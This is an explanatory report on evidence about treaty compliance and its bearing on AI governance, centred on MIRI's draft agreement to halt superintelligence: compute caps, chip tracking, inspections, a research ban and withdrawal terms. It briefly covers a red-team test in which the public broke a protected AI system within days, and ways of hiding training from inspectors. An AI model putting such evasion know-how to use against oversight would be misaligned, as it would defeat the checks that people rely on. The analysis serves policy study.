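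The effects the team did find came mainly through socialisation, in which governments adopt norms from one another. They were much smaller after ratification, and a treaty's entry into force had no measurable effect. If these findings are right, a political commitment might achieve nearly as much as a treaty that lacks enforcement.

These results come from a small and uneven sample. The analysis covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, and only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The effects of arms treaties are also harder to measure than those of trade treaties, because researchers can measure trade in dollars but cannot count the wars a treaty prevented.

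Studies of a single treaty can also disagree. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* reports that the UN convention on children's rights had the worst measured effects of any treaty. The researchers suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards. But *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* cites earlier work that linked ratification to slightly higher vaccination rates for measles, though not for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

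The finding on enforcement is a correlation. Sanctions may make treaties work, or states may accept sanctions mostly where they already intend to comply. The finding on oversight could be biased in the opposite direction. If negotiators demand inspections mainly where they expect cheating, treaties with inspections will tend to have worse results even if the inspections help.

### Which clauses states choose

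In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations. They cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and some are between only two states.

| Clause | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Fixed term | Typical; in over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones |
| Withdrawal clause | 70% |
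| Escape clause, which excuses a party from an obligation in hard times without its leaving | 19% |
| Dispute settlement | About half; under a third of environmental agreements, but about twice that share of human rights agreements |
| Monitoring | Just over half |
| Punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements; far fewer environmental and security ones |

The figures on escape and withdrawal come from her chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*. Only 13 of the agreements had no fixed term, no escape clause and no withdrawal clause.

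Koremenos argues that states fit the clauses to the problem. If they are unsure how an agreement will turn out, they set a fixed term or leave themselves a way to renegotiate or withdraw. If they cannot easily see what the others are doing, they set up central monitoring. If each would gain by cheating, they are more likely to let a third party settle disputes and set punishments. An agreement on technical standards, such as the shape of plugs, needs no punishment because a country gains nothing by using a different standard from everyone else.

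Security agreements seem to be an exception, since few of them contain punishments even though states can gain a lot by cheating. Koremenos (2014) suggests that states sometimes leave punishment out on purpose. The international coffee agreements that began in the 1960s spelled out punishments in detail, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment clause. The great powers did not need one to punish a country that sought nuclear weapons. An AI treaty without written sanctions might therefore still have some force, but mostly against weaker countries.

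Koremenos's figures describe what agreements contain. They do not show whether states obeyed them, or whether agreements with a given clause worked better.

### Notice periods

A withdrawal clause can make a treaty more attractive to join, because states know they can leave if it turns out badly. A long notice period reduces the risk that another member will leave suddenly. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws this argument partly from Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

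Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, which is fairly short compared with the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. It falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten of those agreements require longer notice.

A long delay before withdrawal can shorten a country's absence from a treaty, as happened with the Paris Agreement on climate change. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but no country could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal then took another year. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined, so the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year wait no longer applied, and the exit took a year. A four-month delay would rarely give voters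 enough time to replace the government that gave notice.

### How often states leave

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, so the withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, which may mean that states abandon treaties that have become outdated.

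Helfer's count includes routine withdrawals, such as leaving an old labour convention after ratifying its replacement. It excludes threats to leave, which states sometimes use to win changes in a treaty.

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases in which one state left while the others remained. He found 572 such withdrawals between 1945 and 2010, about one for every 130 of the 74,255 ratifications. The two databases also cover different sets of treaties.

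Schmidt then studied whether other states cooperate less with a state that leaves a treaty. He compared how often the treaty's other members ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left, and compared that change with the change among non-members. In the seven years after a withdrawal, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that had left. Non-members showed no similar reaction, even though they also knew about the withdrawal. The effect spread to other fields only after withdrawals from security and economic treaties. In later work, Schmidt found that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty concerned but slows reform elsewhere.

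*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers 1815 to 2014, found that a single withdrawal generally had no effect on whether an international organisation survived, but the risk that it would end rose with the share of members leaving. If the United States or China left an AI agreement, the organisation might survive, but its limits on AI development could become worthless.

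### Help or punishment

Researchers disagree about why states break treaties, and therefore about how to stop them. The "managerial school" regards most breaches as problems to solve together. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break a treaty deliberately and give three more common reasons:

- Ambiguity: the text does not settle what the treaty allows. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted certain radars only "on the periphery" of a country, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States did not react, which some thought encouraged the Soviet Union to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres inside.
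- Incapacity: a government wants to comply but lacks the money, staff or control over its companies.
- Delay: a treaty requires slow social or economic change, and a country can seem to be in breach before the change is complete.

Chayes and Chayes also explain why states might comply without being threatened. Negotiators write a treaty to suit their governments' interests. Once it is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine, because weighing the costs and benefits each time would take too much effort. Most governments also feel obliged to obey the law.

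On this view, the best remedies are clearer ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective. Russia's late exit from CFC production fits this view, because money to close the factories probably achieved more than the threat of trade restrictions.

Some parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, an agreement on air pollution, missed their targets even though the text was clear and they had enough time. States with greater political capacity did not comply better, and unexpected events explained only a small part of the failures.

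### Why good compliance can mislead

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement. But they argue that most treaties require only slightly more than states would have done anyway. They call the size of the required change a treaty's "depth".

Suppose ten countries each plan to train one model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators consider the caps below, and a country that cheats trains its model as planned. All the numbers are invented.

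| Cap (10²⁵ FLOP) | Penalty | Countries that comply | Total cut (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 7 | No | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| 4 | No | 5 of 10 | 20 |
| 4 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 36 |

Governments that expect half of the others to cheat will not sign the cap of 4 without a penalty. If they cannot agree on a penalty, they will settle for a cap of 9 or 7. A researcher who later studies the signed agreements will find perfect compliance without penalties, and may conclude that penalties are unnecessary. This selection problem arises because nobody signed the agreements that needed penalties, so they are missing from the data.

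Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses much less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces.

In their model of a trade agreement, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Deeper cuts require the threat of longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

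Several agreements fit this argument. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty signed in 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The early Montreal Protocol also seems shallow to Downs and colleagues, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. In world trade, punishment became stronger as the rules became more demanding. Under the old trade agreement, the accused country could veto retaliation, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member opposes it, so the penalty is automatic, like the Iran deal's snapback. However, the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeal body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. A country that lost a case could then delay retaliation by filing an appeal.

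Other agreements fit less well. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and the first START treaty cut warheads by about 40%, both without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have made deep cuts anyway. They may be right, but critics could say the same of almost any successful treaty, because nobody can observe what states would have done without it.

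Chayes and Chayes face a similar difficulty. They concede that no statistic can show how well states comply in general, and ask how anyone should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also acknowledge that a treaty can fail even when its members comply fully. Members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, as algorithms improve, developers could comply with a cap on AI training and still build the systems it was meant to prevent.

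### Applying the evidence to AI

None of these studies can predict how an AI treaty would fare. Hoffman's team, Helfer and Schmidt all left out treaties between just two states, so their results are weak evidence about a deal between the United States and China. Their data also exclude promises by companies. Helfer's 3.5% is an average across treaties on subjects from labour rules to arms control, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a state would leave an AI agreement.

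Because of the selection problem, the good compliance record of ordinary treaties offers little reassurance about a cap that stopped the leading developers from training their next models. Such a cap would require far more of governments than most treaties do. The US–China incident channel requires much less, so if both governments use it as promised, that will not show that they would also keep a limit on training.

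Whether a deep AI agreement needs punishment depends on whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. The argument of Downs and colleagues applies to a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, openness may be enough, and the managerial school's remedies are more promising. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain a breach by the American or Chinese government, but a smaller country that hosts large data centres might need help to inspect them. Ambiguity is a danger for all governments, because terms such as "frontier model" and "AI incident" are hard to define.

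Retaliation also deters cheating only if it comes in time. Breaking a tariff agreement can be expected to bring years of higher tariffs in return, but a country that secretly gained a decisive lead in AI might never face later retaliation. The loss of cooperation that Schmidt measured would hardly deter it either.

Fixed terms and withdrawal rights are common in treaties, so a government that asks for them is not necessarily planning to cheat. A clause that ends the limits once AI is safe would be much more unusual. None of the agreements Finke surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, sets a test for ending the whole treaty once the parties have achieved its purpose.

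## A draft agreement to halt superintelligence, and how it would end

One detailed draft treaty to stop AI development also sets no test for ending it. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that an unsafe one would plausibly cause human extinction. The treaty's 15 articles would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, but let people keep using existing AI. The researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

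Article I bans the development and deployment of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the parties would also have to avoid work that brings it materially closer. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog.

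Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, which can admit other countries and decides by consensus. A technical body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes changes to the limits, but the United States or China can veto its actions. In an emergency, the body's director can change a limit at once, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

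### The limits on training

| Computation used | Rule under Article IV |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is further training of a model that has completed its main training. The draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. The lower limit is meant to stop developers from greatly improving models they already have. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

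The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Like the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships, the cap is well below what had already been built.

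Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low because they do not know where the danger begins, and they expect a limit that is too high to do far more harm than one that is too low. Under Article XIII, the technical body could test models trained between the two thresholds and propose new limits if smaller training runs began to produce dangerous abilities.

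### What 16 chips can do

Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At half that speed, a realistic rate for training, 16 of them perform

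16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

They would need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. Training with 8-bit numbers is less precise but twice as fast, which cuts these times to about a week and two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of this size could secretly pass the reporting threshold, but would need years to reach the banned level.

Larger clusters take much less time. The times below assume 8-bit numbers, again at half of full speed. The last column gives the paper's timetable for registering clusters after the agreement takes effect.

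| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but the authors expect the search for the smallest ones to take up to two years.

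### Finding and watching the chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much power as a sizeable town. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, whose heavy power use could disguise a data centre. For smaller sites, governments would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and informers. Scher thinks it is unclear whether this would work.

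Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed just 10,000 of them, a tenth of the lower estimate, those chips could complete a banned training run in little more than a day.

New chips are easier to track. Scher guesses that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign the treaty, might accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities. Normally only members could buy chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The Council could also cap yearly production to stop countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

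Article VII covers how the chips are used. Groups of chips constantly exchange model updates during a large training run, but exchange far less when answering users' questions. If inspectors allow only slow connections between groups, the owner can still run existing models but cannot easily train a large new one. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of the work an owner declares and compare the results. Chips that reported their own activity would make this simpler, but secure versions probably need two to five years of development. If inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

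These checks have two weak points. Better methods of training across slow connections would defeat the limits on cables. A government could also restrict foreign inspectors' physical access to its military and intelligence data centres, where it would be most likely to run a secret project.

### The ban on research

A cap on computing power loses its effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six, at which point anyone could train it without notifying inspectors. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

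Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. The technical body decides whether each restricted topic is "controlled" or prohibited. Researchers may work on controlled topics under supervision, but nobody may fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

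Checking the research ban would be much harder than counting chips. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. Article IX also provides for auditors inside high-risk organisations, and Article X offers asylum to informers and their families. Scher nevertheless calls these methods "a kitchen sink approach" and is unsure that they would work.

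American courts might also strike down the ban. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech.

A reader of MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* raised the more basic objection that inspectors could not stop someone who was able to build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed can perform in little more than a day. The reader concluded that a plan should not depend on stopping them. The draft's only real answer is its research ban, which is meant to keep anyone from discovering such a method.

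The draft also assumes that humans do most of the research. Scher warned in 2025 that if AI took over that research, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on as well as what developers were training. According to Amodei, AI was already helping to build its successors by September 2026, so the draft's promise that people can keep using existing models is riskier now than when it was written.

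### Who could act against the United States or China?

If American satellites photographed a suspicious building in western China, Washington could use Article X to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council calling for one. But the Council has to agree unanimously, and China has a seat on it, so China could block the inspection, just as the United States could block one at an American site.

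Washington could make a complaint under Article XI instead. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. In five days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the banned amount. If the Council then found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions, but it would again need China's vote.

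The United States and China can therefore each block any official action against itself, although the Council can act against everyone else. But the vetoes also help keep the limits strict, because neither country can raise the limits or approve a mid-sized training run without the other. Inspections would work better under a rule modelled on the Iran deal's snapback, with each inspection going ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. A suspected country could then no longer protect itself with its veto.

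If the Council is deadlocked, Article XII lets any party act alone. That party should normally begin with trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort it can take "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. It needs credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. It must also announce its reasons, its targets and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a Council member that ordered an attack could veto a finding against itself.

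The authors cite precedents such as the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them, and neither could trust the other to keep a promise not to retaliate after a missile hit one of its data centres. They would more plausibly use sanctions, sabotage or the threat to resume racing against each other, and they could make that threat without the draft.

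The legal basis for force is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. States that never joined the agreement would not have accepted the draft's broader reading of self-defence.

The draft has no liability clause. Under it, a party that takes protective action should limit harm to civilians where practical, but does not have to pay if it acts on bad intelligence and destroys a harmless data centre. The draft also makes no provision for people harmed by an AI system. It does discuss compensation for owners who hand over their chips.

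### Can anyone take a model back?

Most of the rollback in the draft concerns hardware. Owners have to move smaller clusters into monitored facilities and may destroy chips only under supervision. The draft does not require anyone to withdraw or delete an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, and the draft restricts only their further training.

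A government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on servers the company controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts. The models came back 19 days later, on 1 July, which shows that Anthropic had kept the weights. The owner of a withdrawn model can quickly bring it back, as Iran could with the centrifuges it put into storage. A company may also keep using a model internally after customers lose access.

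Deleting the weights goes further but is almost impossible to verify. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that an employee could carry out in a pocket. Inspectors can watch a company wipe its servers without learning whether a copy exists elsewhere. The company also keeps its data and methods, so it could train the model again if the cap or the inspectors failed to stop it.

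Neither measure works after a developer has published the weights, because every downloaded copy still runs. The draft's exemption for small clusters would let a small company run even very large models without inspection, since sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to load the trillion-weight model above. To keep rollback possible, an agreement would have to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models.

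### Two opposite endings

Article XV gives the agreement an unlimited duration. A party can leave under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, but must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must give up or disable all its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it leaves, the other parties can take protective actions against it.

These terms would prevent a country from joining to obtain chips and then leaving with them. They would work less well against a major power that wanted to leave to race to superintelligence, since it would have a strong incentive to keep its chips. The paper mentions stronger safeguards that are not in the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several countries renew the chips' licences. They could also place important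 data centres in other countries, which could seize them if a party left.

The articles do not specify when AI would be safe enough for the limits to end. The report containing them suggests conditions, including a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. It also suggests a single AI project under global monitoring. But the Council can change the limits whenever the United States and China agree, even if these conditions have not been met. Other members can attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but cannot vote on them.

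Under Finke's five-year plan, by contrast, the limits end unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing them or agree to extend them for two more years. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.

A deadlock would therefore leave the draft's limits in place, and a country that thinks AI has become safe could not loosen them without its rival's consent. Finke's plan would instead let the limits lapse within seven years, even if a country still thought AI was dangerous. If superintelligence could be as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, an unnecessary extra year would do much less harm than ending the halt too early. That favours the draft's rule, although a halt with no agreed way out gives governments more reason to break it.

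Finke bases his four months' notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, although the fastest planned construction at gigawatt scale takes 12 months. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. He assumes that the signatories cannot prevent or predict this.

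This calculation depends on the size of the cap. Finke has in mind a run that would occupy a whole frontier data centre. At the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider with 1,000 H100s could finish a run in 12 days and might already own a suitable building. Four months would then be too slow, and the signatories would have to rely on keeping chips out of the country. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

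| Clause | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Caps on training and unmonitored clusters; restrictions on research | A cap on training that rises in steps |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, informers and intelligence | Taken from other proposals |
| Sanctions | Council measures by consensus; sanctions, sabotage or force by single parties | No new ones; mainly damage to reputation |
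| Liability | Empty | Empty |
| Rollback | Owners move, surrender or disable chips; released models stay in use | Empty |
| Duration | Unlimited; 12 months' notice | Five years, perhaps two more; four months' notice |

### How would anyone know that AI is safe enough?

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria. A condition is accurate if the parties can meet it only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it, and if people who want to keep the limits cannot unfairly block it. It is verifiable if all parties can tell whether they have met it. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves a state a plausible way out when its view of AI changes. It has precedent if a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

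He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments see the risk from AI as comparable to the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. A government that took the danger less seriously would care more about sovereignty and clear tests.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
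|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

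No type scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Everyone can check whether a date has passed, but a date doesn't measure risk. Progress in safety research is what matters, but experts disagree about how to measure it. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had allowed the parties to lift the limits once a system survived 3,000 hours of attacks, they could have done so because of a defence that the public broke in less than a week.

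Counting accidents has other problems. One database recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents, and a year with few incidents under restricted models would be little evidence of how safe stronger ones are. A council of experts could weigh all the evidence, but governments might refuse to let it decide for them, perhaps because they care more about unemployment than the experts do or are willing to accept more risk.

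Finke's recommendation leaves the conditions to be set later, so he cannot grade it for accuracy or verifiability. The delay gives researchers time to study how the limits affect safety work before anyone writes the test. But the parties would still have to agree on a test by the end of year five, when some of them might be months away from a large profit or a military advantage.

### What critics say, and how the authors reply

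The draft would let two governments know where nearly all the world's AI chips are, decide which research is legal and shut down data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence first might gain unrivalled power, and control could rest with between one and ten people. They suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin at once, long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

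A halt would also deprive people of whatever better general-purpose models might have contributed to medicine or science, though they could keep today's models and develop specialised systems. The authors concede this and other losses, including that of the American lead in AI, but argue that no society would accept a 10% chance of extinction from any other industry. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably reject the draft.

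The authors also concede that secret projects could defeat the agreement. They expect intelligence agencies to notice any large effort, but a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention. They add that leaders who suspected a hidden project might end the agreement and build superintelligence themselves, which could restart the race even if nobody had cheated.

Another objection is that the halt need not last decades, because AI could soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might already reduce the risk substantially, and governments could end a longer one early. But the researchers would not rely on AI to solve the problem, because early systems may be too weak and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

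### Slower development instead of a halt

Other proposals would let development continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a computing threshold that triggers strict oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's management and information security.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more ambitious plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course for governments called Plan A. The United States and China agree to prevent AI from improving itself at runaway speed, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They verify each other's compliance and use the extra decade to solve alignment and distribute the power from AI more widely. Life would still change fast. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, told Semafor.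 According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Plan A's supporters want to keep developing AI partly because more capable systems that people can still control might speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues consider this bet irresponsible. But the groups are close on diplomacy. Lifland names both Plan A and the MIRI draft, which he calls "Plan S", as deals the United States should try to negotiate with China.

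Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that fear of a common danger does not settle which country ends up stronger. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The MIRI draft has the same problem because it would require the United States to give up its lead and China to accept that it can never take one.

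MIRI expects that governments would adopt its draft in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and later limit training. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the middle stage, but the published terms do not include notice of training runs.

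### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, suggests a different way to make promises credible. States would deploy AI agents that follow orders except where an order would break a chosen treaty. If a treaty banned attacks on power grids, an agent would refuse an official's order to disable one. Because a state's own agents would refuse to break the treaty, rival states might not need to monitor its instructions to them as intrusively.

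For the idea to work, developers would have to build agents that interpret legal texts reliably and do not look for loopholes. The article argues that international law should attribute the agents' actions to the state that deploys them, so the state remains responsible if they break the treaty anyway. It also considers special rules and tribunals for disputes about what the text means.

Rivals would still have to verify which agents a state was using. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and keep an unrestricted copy on a secret server. Even if an agent obeyed a ban on large training runs, human engineers could still start one. The method would be most useful for promises about what AI agents themselves do, such as staying out of another country's hospitals and power grids.
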